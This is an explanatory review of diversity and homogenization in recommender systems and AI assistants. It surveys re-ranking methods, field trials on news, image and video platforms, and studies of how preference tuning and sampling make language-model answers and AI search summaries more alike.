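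YouTube's version raises this score to a small power and multiplies it by the video's ordinary quality score. Increasing the power from 0.005 to 0.04 steadily increased diversity and lowered the predicted relevance of the page. The main test used only two intents, watching a channel the person had never seen and returning to a familiar one. The system learns these intents from what people watch, so it may miss an intent that the page gave them no chance to act on.

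### Matching a person's past mix

Calibration, which Harald Steck proposed for recommenders in 2018, aims for a list with the same mix of categories as the person's history. If 70% of what someone read was about football and 30% about the economy, a calibrated list of ten has seven football articles and three on the economy. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, give Steck's measure of the mismatch, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

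KL = Σ p(c) × log(p(c)/q(c)), summed over every category c

Here p(c) is the category's share of the history and q(c) is its share of the list. Because the formula breaks down if a category is missing from the list, the calculation mixes a little of p into q. With 1% mixed in and natural logarithms, a list with seven football articles and three on the economy scores 0. A list split evenly scores 0.08, one with nine football articles scores 0.15, and one with ten scores 1.13. The penalty is largest when the list drops one of the reader's interests altogether. A re-ranker can subtract this score from relevance as it builds a list, much as MMR subtracts similarity.

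Calibration keeps a reader's minor interests represented in the list but doesn't introduce new ones. For someone who has read only football articles, a list of ten football articles is perfectly calibrated. A reader's history also partly reflects what an earlier recommender chose to show, so matching it can preserve that system's mistakes.

### Showing uncertain items to learn about them

None of these methods helps much when the system has underestimated an item's relevance. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) notes that a system which always shows its current best ranking may never collect the evidence to correct such a mistake. Exploration means showing some items in part to learn how people respond to them.

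Li and colleagues use a common technique called Thompson sampling to choose categories of video. For each category, the system draws a random number

θ ~ Beta(S + α, F + β)

where S and F count positive and negative responses, α and β represent what it assumed beforehand, and Beta is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The categories with the highest draws get shown. With little data the draws vary widely, so an uncertain category sometimes beats a better-established one.

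The same procedure would help the obscure film in the earlier streaming example, which always ranked below the famous one because its estimated play rate was 7.5% against about 10%. If the system instead ranks the films by draws from their Beta distributions (with the same prior as before, α = 5 and β = 95), the obscure film ranks first about 15% of the time. If one in five viewers plays it, its estimate rises to 13.2% after 100 more showings, above that of the famous film.

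If viewers don't like an explored video, its showings were wasted, and the people who saw it got a worse recommendation for the benefit of later users. Li and colleagues limit this risk by choosing the explored videos from a pool that viewers have already received well. Their system also occasionally adjusts category weights late in the ranking, lowering the weight of a category the user watches a lot and raising that of a new one that a model predicts the user might watch next.

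### Varied lists that are all alike

Apart from exploration, all the methods so far diversify one person's list without regard to what other people are recommended. If everyone has the same list, making it more varied just gives everyone the same mixed list, as in the earlier case.

Diversifying each person's list can make people's lists more alike. Suppose a second reader prefers economic news. For this reader, article C has a relevance of 0.9, a very similar economy article D has 0.85, and A has 0.6. Without diversification, the first reader gets A and B and the second gets C and D, so the lists share no articles. MMR with a weight of 0.7 gives the first reader A and C, and the second C and A. Each list is more varied, but both now contain the same two articles, and the HHI over articles doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

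With thousands of articles to choose from, lists would rarely overlap this completely, but they could still overlap considerably if the items that add variety tend to be popular. Calibration carries less of this risk because people with different histories get different mixes, though people with the same mix can still get the same articles. Exploration tends to make lists differ because two people with identical histories can get different random draws.

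### Spreading recommendations over the catalogue

Gediminas Adomavicius and YoungOk Kwon made aggregate diversity the explicit goal, and measured it by counting how many different items appear on at least one person's list. One of their techniques sets a minimum predicted rating, such as 4 out of 5, and ranks the items that meet it from least to most popular. People still get items they are likely to enjoy, but fewer of those items are popular.

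*Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity* (2011) treats diversification as a matching problem and links each user to every item that would suit them. Suppose three readers get one article each. All three would like a popular article H, the first would also like J, and the second would also like K. Ranking by relevance might give everyone H. An algorithm that plans for all three at once gives J to the first, K to the second and H to the third, so the group reads three articles instead of one.

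This count is easy to inflate. If 901 of 1,000 readers get the same article and each of the other 99 gets a different one, the count is 100, but the HHI is still 0.81. Measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient reflect this concentration better. Even when a system scores well on these measures, an individual could get ten obscure football articles, whose predicted ratings are more likely to be wrong because they are based on little data.

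Li and colleagues use a simpler correction across the catalogue, ranking each video by how far its predicted response exceeds the average for its category. A religious video can then outrank a film clip with a higher raw score if it exceeds its own category's average by more. This helps less popular categories without coordinating what different users get.

### How much should readers have in common?

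People who share a government arguably need to know about some of the same events, so spreading news readers over as many articles as possible may be the wrong goal. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) contrasts descriptive diversity, or how different items are, with normative diversity, which relates variety to democratic aims. Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five normative measures. Fragmentation measures between-person diversity and is high when readers get different news stories. Representation compares the viewpoints on a reader's list with a chosen mix.

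The right values depend on what a news organisation thinks democracy requires. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, set out the expectations under four theories:

| Theory of democracy | Purpose of the recommender | Fragmentation | Mix of viewpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | Serve each reader's own interests | High | No set mix |
| Participatory | Prepare people to take part in public life | Low | In proportion to the available news |
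| Deliberative | Support debate between different views | Low | Equal shares |
| Critical | Give a platform to unheard voices | No set level | More space for rarer views |

Between-person diversity should be low under two of the four theories, at least in the events people read about. Under the participatory theory, readers should see the same topics but not necessarily the same articles, much like the four news readers who each got their own mixed list.

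RADio calculates all five measures in the same way, by comparing two distributions P and Q. For Fragmentation, these are the shares of each news story on two readers' lists. The distance between them is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = √( H((P + Q)/2) − H(P)/2 − H(Q)/2 )

H is entropy, with base-2 logarithms. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Stories near the top count more, with weights of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If two readers get two stories each, their Fragmentation is 0.58 when they share only the top story and 0.82 when they share only the second. The same formula can compare one person's recommendations with their reading history if P comes from that history. Comparing every pair of readers in a large audience would take too long, so RADio samples pairs at random.

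*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses these measures, stresses that a high score is neither good nor bad in itself. *D-RDW* (2025) accordingly judges news recommenders by how close they come to chosen target values, which need not call for the most varied result possible.

The measures are only as good as their labels, some of which are crude. RADio represents viewpoints by the politicians and parties an article mentions. In its test on Microsoft news data, people counted as minority voices if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. An editor relying on that score could end up promoting articles that quote obscure people from the majority.

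## What happened when platforms diversified their lists

Researchers can test a diversification method on stored data by reordering old lists and measuring how similar the items are. But they need a trial with real users to find out whether people click less, like the service less or stop coming back. In most trials, use held steady or rose slightly when the system added variety by choosing among items that suited the person. Use fell in several trials where the system made recommendations much less relevant or withheld popular material. None of the trials directly measured whether different people's lists became less alike, so they are weak evidence about homogenization.

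### Variety among relevant items

Editors at the Dutch news site NU.nl worried that personalization would narrow the range of topics each reader saw. Verachtert and colleagues therefore ran a two-week trial in January 2025 that randomly divided the site's users into four equal groups. One group got ordinary personalized lists, and another got lists that alternated between topics. For the other two, the system removed the most redundant articles, comparing them by embeddings from the language model BERT in one group and by TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rare words, in the other.

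| Version | Intra-list similarity | Most common number of topics in five articles | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No diversification | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Taking turns between topics | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removing redundant articles (BERT) | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |
| Removing redundant articles (TF-IDF) | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |

The BERT version had the least repetitive lists and the highest click rate, although the gain was only 0.3 percentage points. Its low similarity score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers calculated the score with the same embeddings that the system had used to remove articles.

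A varied list can get more clicks because the system doesn't know exactly what a reader wants at that moment. The reader in the earlier example wanted football with a probability of 0.6 and economic news with a probability of 0.4. If the list has two football articles with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.85, the probability that the reader enjoys at least one is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.15), or 0.59. Replacing the second with an economy article whose relevance is 0.6 raises the probability to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.78. Verachtert and colleagues explain their result similarly. In the BERT version, general news took up a smaller share of recommendations than before but received a larger share of clicks.

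Alternating between topics reduced clicks. The alternating version recommended about as much sport as the TF-IDF version, but sport's share of clicks differed greatly between the two groups. This is probably because the alternating version's topic quota sent sport to everyone, while the TF-IDF version sent it mainly to people who follow it.

Pinterest ran a much larger trial of its system for recommending fashion images of people with more varied skin tones. For a month in spring 2023, users in the United States and five other English-speaking countries who clicked on a fashion image saw either the usual related images or a more varied selection. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* covers 638,683 of these users. With the new system, the first 20 suggestions included all four of Pinterest's skin-tone groups three times as often, and images from the two darker groups appeared about a third more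 often. People saved about 15% more of those images, and each person's saves spread more evenly over the four groups. Total saves, login days and the number of images people hid did not detectably change.

Total saves rose by an estimated 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 4%. A second trial, with 838,304 users, added variety in body types and had a narrower interval of about 1.5% either side of zero. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but neither trial rules out a 1% loss, which could matter a lot to a platform of this size.

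Saves of images from the darker groups also rose much less than their showings, so each showing seems to have led to fewer saves on average. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* nevertheless reports a higher save rate for these images, calculated separately for each set of suggestions. Both can be true because that calculation gives a set with one such image as much weight as a set with ten. But the gap weakens the paper's argument that people were actively choosing these images and not just seeing more of them.

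Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran another field experiment, reported in *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*. According to the summary in *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, active users discovered more content when recommendations became more varied, and overall engagement stayed the same. In both experiments, diversification changed what people used more than how much they used.

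### Who gains from more breadth

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. Pinterest's researchers picked out users who had been in the top fifth both for the variety of skin tones they saw and for how often they saved images from the darker groups. Total saves by these users rose by about 11%. Saves by everyone else fell slightly, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

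The supply of images helps explain the difference, because replacing two images in every 20 mattered more to people who had been seeing few of the ones they preferred. People who preferred images from the darker groups went from about 4 of them in every 20 suggestions to 6, an increase of 50%. People who preferred images from the lighter groups went from 16 to 14, a drop of 12.5%.

In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) report a trial on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, that found gains for a different sort of user. They first interviewed 17 active users. Twelve of 16 felt that the site had at some point pigeonholed them with overly narrow recommendations, but six of the ten who expressed an attitude to this were neutral, since a narrow list can be handy for someone who knows what they want.

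The researchers then divided 1,859 active users into two groups by how varied their rated films were. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to one of three home pages. One was unchanged, one had an extra row of broad recommendations at the top, and one had that row plus a slider for choosing among five levels of variety. The trial lasted six weeks, and the researchers tracked people for another three months after removing the new features.

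People with narrow tastes logged in more often when they had either new feature. During the trial they averaged 5.7 logins a month with the unchanged page, 7.0 with the extra row and 8.3 with the slider. The differences continued after the features were removed, at 4.3, 5.7 and 6.2 logins a month. People with broad tastes seemed to find less that they wanted. With the slider, they added 0.69 films to their wishlists per session, against 1.03 in their control group. The extra row had no clear effect on their wishlists during the trial, but afterwards those who had used it added 0.52 films per session, against 0.88 in the control group. The films people rated did not become clearly more varied in either group.

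Some of these results may be luck. Seven measures, two kinds of user, two new designs and two periods make 56 comparisons with a control group, and about three of them would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. The login result is the most convincing because it appeared both during and after the trial.

Diversifying lists at Pinterest benefited people who already sought out variety, while at MovieLens it mostly benefited people who didn't. What people consumed in the past may be a poor guide to who wants more variety, since it partly reflects what the system showed them.

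### Where variety had a cost

The largest drop in use was in a small study of short videos. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) had 30 university students use a video app for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from the same category as the video. For the other two, they came evenly from all five categories in the app. Half the students started with each version.

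The median watch time per session was 35% lower with varied suggestions than with similar ones (700 seconds compared with 1,079). Students also spent less time on each video and went back to the main feed more often. They were about equally likely to leave the app after a video in both cases (3.0% and 2.5%). The varied version spread suggestions over the categories regardless of what a student liked, so it resembles NU.nl's topic quota more than NU.nl's BERT version. Kim and Lee don't report how satisfied the students were, and some people might prefer to spend six minutes less on short videos.

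*Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a 53-day deployment of a recommender that let users switch on a more varied ranking. The click rate was 65.37% with the standard ranking and 3.3 percentage points lower with the varied one. The rate for the varied ranking also declined slightly over time. Because people chose the ranking themselves, some of the gap could reflect who switched on the varied ranking, or when. Users rated their satisfaction with the system at 3.93 out of 5 on average, but this score combines both rankings.

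Clicks and satisfaction can also move in different directions. In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner paid people to save at least five news articles and return 48 hours later for a personalized feed. In the "aligned" feed, 70% of the articles resembled the ones they had saved, compared with 30% in the "disaligned" feed. Among the 166 people who came back, those with the disaligned feed clicked on fewer articles on average (4.06 against 5.51) but reported higher satisfaction with the ones they chose (4.34 out of 5 against 4.15).

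The satisfaction gap could easily be chance. The larger drop in clicks in the disaligned group had a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper calls it not significant. Still, a company that looked only at clicks would have rejected a feed that people liked at least as much. Ratings can also get worse. In a test with 1,064 people, a diversity nudge in a book app made them find the recommendations less relevant.

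Limiting popular material reduces viewing, but it may increase the supply of new content. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day trial in January 2021 on a large, unnamed video platform. The platform left videos by a random 15% of its most-followed creators out of the treatment group's recommendations. In a sample of 100,000 users, this lowered the typical popularity of the creators people watched by about 26%. Watch time fell by 1.34%, while the number of videos people uploaded rose by 2.71%.

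People may have uploaded more because they spent less time watching, or because seeing lesser-known creators made them think their own videos had a chance. The trial could not separate these explanations. Likes, comments and shares per video did not detectably change as uploads rose. Everyone in the sample had recently uploaded something, so people who only watch may react differently.

Zeng and colleagues' data showed a clear 1.34% loss in watch time, but a loss of that size in total saves would have been well within the margin of error of Pinterest's first trial.

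### Variety that people don't notice

In March 2025, NU.nl asked app users to rate a page of 20 recommendations. Everyone got the diversified BERT version in the first week and the undiversified version in the second, and about 180 people answered each week. Respondents rated the diversified recommendations as more relevant, at 3.69 out of 5 against 3.38. But they rated them slightly lower for variety, at 3.48 against 3.67, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

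This comparison is much weaker than the click trial. The two groups saw different weeks of news, and only about 1.5% of the people who got the survey answered it. A week with more interesting stories could have raised the relevance score. It's harder to explain why nobody seemed to notice a drop of about a third in intra-list similarity, unless the measure captures something readers don't think of as variety. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that people notice a change of topic more than a change of subject within a topic. For example, a reader might see articles on a transfer, an injury and a stadium as three football stories.

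Kasangu and colleagues found a similar gap. People with the aligned feed said that 71% of its articles were familiar, compared with 36% for the disaligned feed, so the manipulation worked. Yet both groups rated the variety of topics almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82. The feeds differed in how closely they matched each person's past choices, and articles that are unfamiliar to a reader can still be similar to each other.

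Expectations also affect these ratings. After the MovieLens trial, users rated on a five-point scale whether the site was now showing them a narrower or broader set of films. Broad-taste users in the control group had no new features, but a message at the start had told them that they might see different content. Their average rating was 3.47, on the "broader" side of the midpoint. Broad-taste users with the extra row or the slider averaged only slightly higher, at 3.63 and 3.54.

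A platform could therefore meet a diversity target without its readers noticing more variety. That might be acceptable if the aim is to remove near-duplicates, since NU.nl's readers clicked more without perceiving more variety. But it would be a problem for a platform that wants to make people aware of a wider range of subjects.

### When the recommender learns from the change

Most trials compare two versions of a list as if the recommender were fixed. But a recommender that keeps training will learn from how people respond to unfamiliar items, and may then change what it shows them.

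Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce night-time use of one of China's largest short-video platforms, not to diversify what people watched. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted the ranking of short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and it ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

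Night-time use rose by 14.75% in the group that got the boost, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Overall use was still 0.8–1% higher in the following six weeks, and night-time use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any. The campaign gave it evidence of that interest, and it then showed these users more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about news and books.

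The campaign would then have worked as unplanned exploration. But the effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder. For people who saw one because of the boost, the estimates imply that night-time use nearly doubled that week, after a single clip of under thirty seconds. The feed changed little by comparison. Games, the category with the largest relative gain, rose from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. The recommender probably learned from the campaign, but it's less certain that this explains the whole effect.

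If the mechanism is right, a short trial could make diversification look better or worse than it would over a longer period. When people respond well to an unfamiliar item, the recommender learns to rank similar items higher, and the extra variety can outlast the re-ranking that introduced it. If people ignore such items, the recommender ranks them lower, and the re-ranker must give up more relevance each time to keep the list varied. On Spotify, where listeners' choices could not influence the podcast suggestions, the effects faded quickly after the trial.

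Pinterest has some longer-term evidence from about 800,000 users who had not taken part in the experiment. Nine months after it launched the new system for everyone, their total saves were about the same as before and their saves were still more varied, though less so than during the trial. There was no control group because everyone had the new system by then, so other changes on the platform or in fashion could account for some of the difference.

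### Did people become less alike?

The clearest evidence that diversification can also make people more alike comes from POPROX, a research platform that emails US readers personalized newsletters of Associated Press stories. In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) divided 120 readers into three groups for five weeks in 2025. All the newsletters matched each reader's past mix of topics. Two groups' newsletters also matched the balance of domestic and world news in that day's Associated Press output. For one of those two groups, a language model rewrote some headlines to connect unfamiliar stories with the reader's interests.

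Matching the newsletters to the day's news supply reduced the mismatch between their balance and that of the day's news by 92–97%, and the mismatch in what people clicked on by 92–93%. The click rate didn't change significantly, but only 67 readers clicked on anything, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The rewritten headlines made no clear difference overall. Only 28 people answered any surveys, too few to tell whether readers were more satisfied.

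Each reader got a more balanced newsletter, but the balance was the same for everyone, so readers' mixes of domestic and world news almost certainly became more alike.

A simple example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose one reader's articles are 90% football and 10% politics, and another's are the reverse. Two articles picked at random from the same reader's list have an 18% chance of being on different topics, while two picked from different readers' lists have an 82% chance. If an editor moves the readers to 70–30 and 30–70, the chance within a list rises to 42%, but the chance between readers falls to 58%. The two chances add up to 100% both times because the pair's combined reading is still half football and half politics. As long as the overall mix of topics is fixed, giving each person a wider variety of topics makes people's reading more alike.

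A platform can get around this by changing the overall mix, as Pinterest did, or by giving people different items on the same topics. The broad list on MovieLens did something like the second. The researchers had sorted all the films into 24 clusters, and each page of the list contained one film from every cluster. Everyone got the same mix of kinds of film, but which films they got depended on their predicted ratings. If the films did differ, this is like the case of the four news readers who each got their own mixed list, but the researchers didn't report how many films people's lists had in common.

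The other trials also don't show whether diversification made what users saw less alike. NU.nl wanted its recommendations to cover as many of the day's articles as possible, but Verachtert and colleagues don't report whether diversification increased that coverage. Leaving out popular creators probably reduced the overlap between viewers' feeds, but everyone could have received the next most popular creators instead. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration across users in a Netflix experiment and found a small fall, but Netflix's engineers were improving the recommender, not diversifying it.

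Platforms could fill this gap with little extra work, because they already log what each person sees. They could count how many items random pairs of users in the treatment group both saw, and compare that with the same count for the control group.

### How far to trust the trials

Companies decide which of their tests become public, and a company that lost users by diversifying its lists has little reason to publish the result. Two of the three researchers in the NU.nl trial work for DPG Media, the site's publisher. The Pinterest paper was a partnership with the company, and baseline engagement and the total number of people in the trial are confidential. Random assignment protects these trials against many errors, but favourable trials are probably over-represented among published results.

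NU.nl and Pinterest, the two commercial platforms with good results, are named, while the platforms where watch time fell or a sleep campaign backfired are anonymous. Companies may be less willing to be associated with bad results, though there could be other reasons for the anonymity.

Small academic studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because with only 30 students a difference has to be large to stand out from chance. The 35% drop in watch time may well be an overestimate.

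None of the trials ran long enough to show whether more varied lists eventually make people leave a service. The shortest lasted days and the longest less than two months. The MovieLens logins are the best evidence on retention, but they come from a non-commercial site with unusually active users. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* also found that people with more varied saves logged in more often later, after accounting for their earlier activity. But this is only a correlation, like the one between varied listening and staying with Spotify.

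In the table below, a dash means that the sources give no result.

| Trial | Within-person diversity | Between-person diversity | Engagement | Stated satisfaction | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verachtert and colleagues, NU.nl (BERT version) | Higher | – | Slightly more clicks | Higher relevance, but no rise in perceived variety | – |
| *Designing Inclusive Platforms*, Pinterest | Higher | – | No clear change | – | No clear change in login days over a month |
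| Chen and colleagues | More discovery by active users | – | No change | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues, POPROX | Closer to the day's news balance | – | No clear change | Too few answers | – |
| Sun and colleagues, MovieLens | No clear change in films rated | – | Mixed | No clear change in film ratings | More logins by narrow-taste users |
| *Beyond Centralization* | – | – | Fewer clicks | One average for both rankings | – |
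| Kasangu and colleagues | No change in perceived variety | – | Fewer clicks, but uncertain | No clear change | – |
| Kim and Lee | More categories suggested | – | Less watch time | – | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | – | – | Less watch time, more uploads | – | – |

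## Why assistants give many people similar text

An assistant writes each answer afresh, but people who ask it the same thing often get much the same text.

Assistants can make people's reading more alike in four ways. They can give similar answers to the same question, summarise sources with the same emphasis, and cite a narrow range of sources, which then get more readers. People also read emails, essays and stories that others wrote with an assistant, even if they never use one themselves. The evidence is strongest for answers and assisted writing, and most mixed for cited sources.

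### How training narrows the answers

Pretraining makes a model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, so a model with no further training (a base model) should be about as varied as its data. Sourati and colleagues point out that these data over-represent English speakers, rich countries and better-off people, so the common answers a model learns come disproportionately from those groups. Developers also train on much of the same public web text, which gives their models a similar starting point.

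Preference tuning changes the probabilities further. In a standard version, a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each answer y a score r(y). The developer then adjusts the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the base model. The ideal solution is

tuned probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model.

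Suppose a base model gives one bakery name a probability of 0.3 and four others 0.175 each. If the leading name scores 1.25 × β higher than the others, tuning multiplies its weight relative to theirs by e^1.25, or about 3.5. Its probability rises to 0.6 and the others fall to 0.1 each, as in the earlier bakery example. The chance that two strangers get the same name rises from 21% to 40%.

Tuning can also turn a small majority preference into a near-uniform answer. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the odds that people prefer one answer to the other equal e raised to the difference in their scores. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the scores differ by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a base model that gave A and B equal probability would end up giving A 98% of the time. This can happen even if nobody dislikes B, because the developer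 only asked which answer is better and then trained the model to give it.

If the reward model scored all the answers equally, the formula would not change the base model's proportions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models give equally good answers equal scores. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and other language models. The scores matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because ratings of similar answers differ less and so leave less to predict. But whenever a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, tuning makes that answer more common.

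The last step is sampling. Developers can set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while one of 0.5 would raise the bakery name's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 (if each name were a single token). Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Excluding these tokens and using a temperature below 1 both help keep answers coherent, but they also favour the most common answer.

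### Reviews of 742 books

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models at different stages of training with the kind of human text they had probably learned from. They collected ten human reviews for each of 742 books on the review site Goodreads and had each model write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled every review as positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the labels for each book, with 1 meaning entirely positive.

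| Source of the reviews | Share of books with an average above 0.95 |
| --- | --- |
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained to imitate example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, with preference tuning | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The narrowing seems to come mainly from the training that follows pretraining. Pretraining itself doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the base model criticised books nearly as often as people did. Sampling doesn't seem to be either, because Llama 2 chat was this positive even at a temperature of 1.2, which gives less likely words a better chance of being chosen.

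It's harder to say how much of the effect comes from preference tuning. Vicuna had none, but its example answers came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may reproduce patterns in ChatGPT's answers. Different teams also tuned Vicuna and Llama 2 chat on different data, and all these models are old. Still, other researchers have repeatedly found that tuned models give less varied output than base models, and the formula above explains why.

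Someone who asks one of these models about a divisive novel will probably get a favorable review, and so will everyone else who asks. Each person could be happy with the review they got.

### Different models, similar answers

Different assistants also tend to give people similar text. Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, to more than 70 models, and reported on 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average cosine similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

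Responses from DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both models used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though models from the same company are more likely to share training data.

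Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models are so similar. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other companies' models wrote, as Vicuna's developers did. If companies use similar judges that reward the same kinds of answer, tuning could also make their models more alike, even when the base models differ.

Two answers to the same request will share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary whatever ideas they contain, so a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it seems next to the 0.1–0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and between 20% and 32%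 of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Counting ideas directly is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Two people who each got one of these answers at random would have about a 65% chance of both getting a river. In a set of answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river.

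But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and we don't know how often they would do so if asked the same question, because neither team has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tested, so it isn't a typical example.

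Switching to another assistant probably makes some difference. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, compared with one if every model had its own distinct way of answering and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

### What goes missing

Similarity scores can't show which ideas disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied which ideas disappear from models' answers about climate change. They asked eight families of open models to give the best solution in one sentence, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each wording. They then sorted the keywords from the answers into 48 topics and compared base models with versions that had been through all the later training, including preference tuning.

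The later training made renewable energy and energy efficiency much more prominent, and social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less prominent. A similar test on poverty and homelessness found more mentions of retraining and universal basic income, and fewer of pension reform and changes to how landlords operate.

Peter and colleagues overstate the change when they write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear. Their figure, 44.7, is a ratio of odds, and it compares large tuned models with small base models, so it includes the effect of size. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 would give a probability of 92%, which is less than five times as likely. That would still be a big change, since almost everyone who asked would read about renewable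 energy.

Asking for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence also encourages a standard answer. A longer reply might include some of the missing topics. Which topics are missing also changes as companies release new models. Recent commercial models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more than the older tuned models did, but they mentioned economic alternatives even less.

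Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, looked at factual claims and found a more encouraging trend. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different wordings, split the answers into separate claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated

D = exp(−Σ p × ln p), summed over every distinct claim

where p is a claim's share of the total. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model spread its answers evenly over 1,000 claims, D would be 1,000, and it would be lower if a few claims dominated.

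Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's claims were the most varied, with an average score of 2,621, but a set of up to 40 web pages from an ordinary Google search scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. Giving a model web pages to consult made its claims more varied.

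Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so an individual wouldn't necessarily learn more from a search. But different people click on different pages, so the comparison gives some idea of what a whole population might come across. Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims with Wikipedia articles. In five of the eight countries they could compare, claims about local subjects reflected the English article significantly more than the one in the local language, and the reverse was true in none of the eight.

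### How summaries treat their sources

When an assistant searches the web, it also determines how much of each page to use. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems, including Google's AI Overviews and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. They split a sample of the answers into single statements and used another model to estimate how well each cited page supported those statements.

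In Google's summaries, support from Wikipedia pages was 5.4 percentage points above average, and support from social media and forums was 22.1 points below. A list of sources can therefore look more varied than the text above it. However, the test doesn't measure which sources deserved more space, so the forum pages may have been less relevant. Short pages also seemed neglected, but that result largely disappeared when the researchers changed how they matched statements to pages.

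The summaries also sounded more certain. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common when GPT-4o-mini searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60% less common in Google's summaries. This could make disputed matters look settled to many people at once.

Ordinary search results show disagreement more openly than an AI search system, which gives its user a single answer. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested questions that call for a yes, a no or a mixed answer. The top ten Google results all supported the same answer for only 16% of them.

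However, that answer isn't always the same. When the researchers repeated the questions five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed, depending on the system, even though they set the temperature to 0 where they could. In Google's AI Overview, the first answer was that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and the second was that it does. This is more like case B in the example of the four news readers, where each reader sees one topic but the topics differ. Here each person sees one side of a question, and another may see the other side. The changing answers increase between-person diversity, but hardly anyone would want it to increase this way.

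### Which sources get cited

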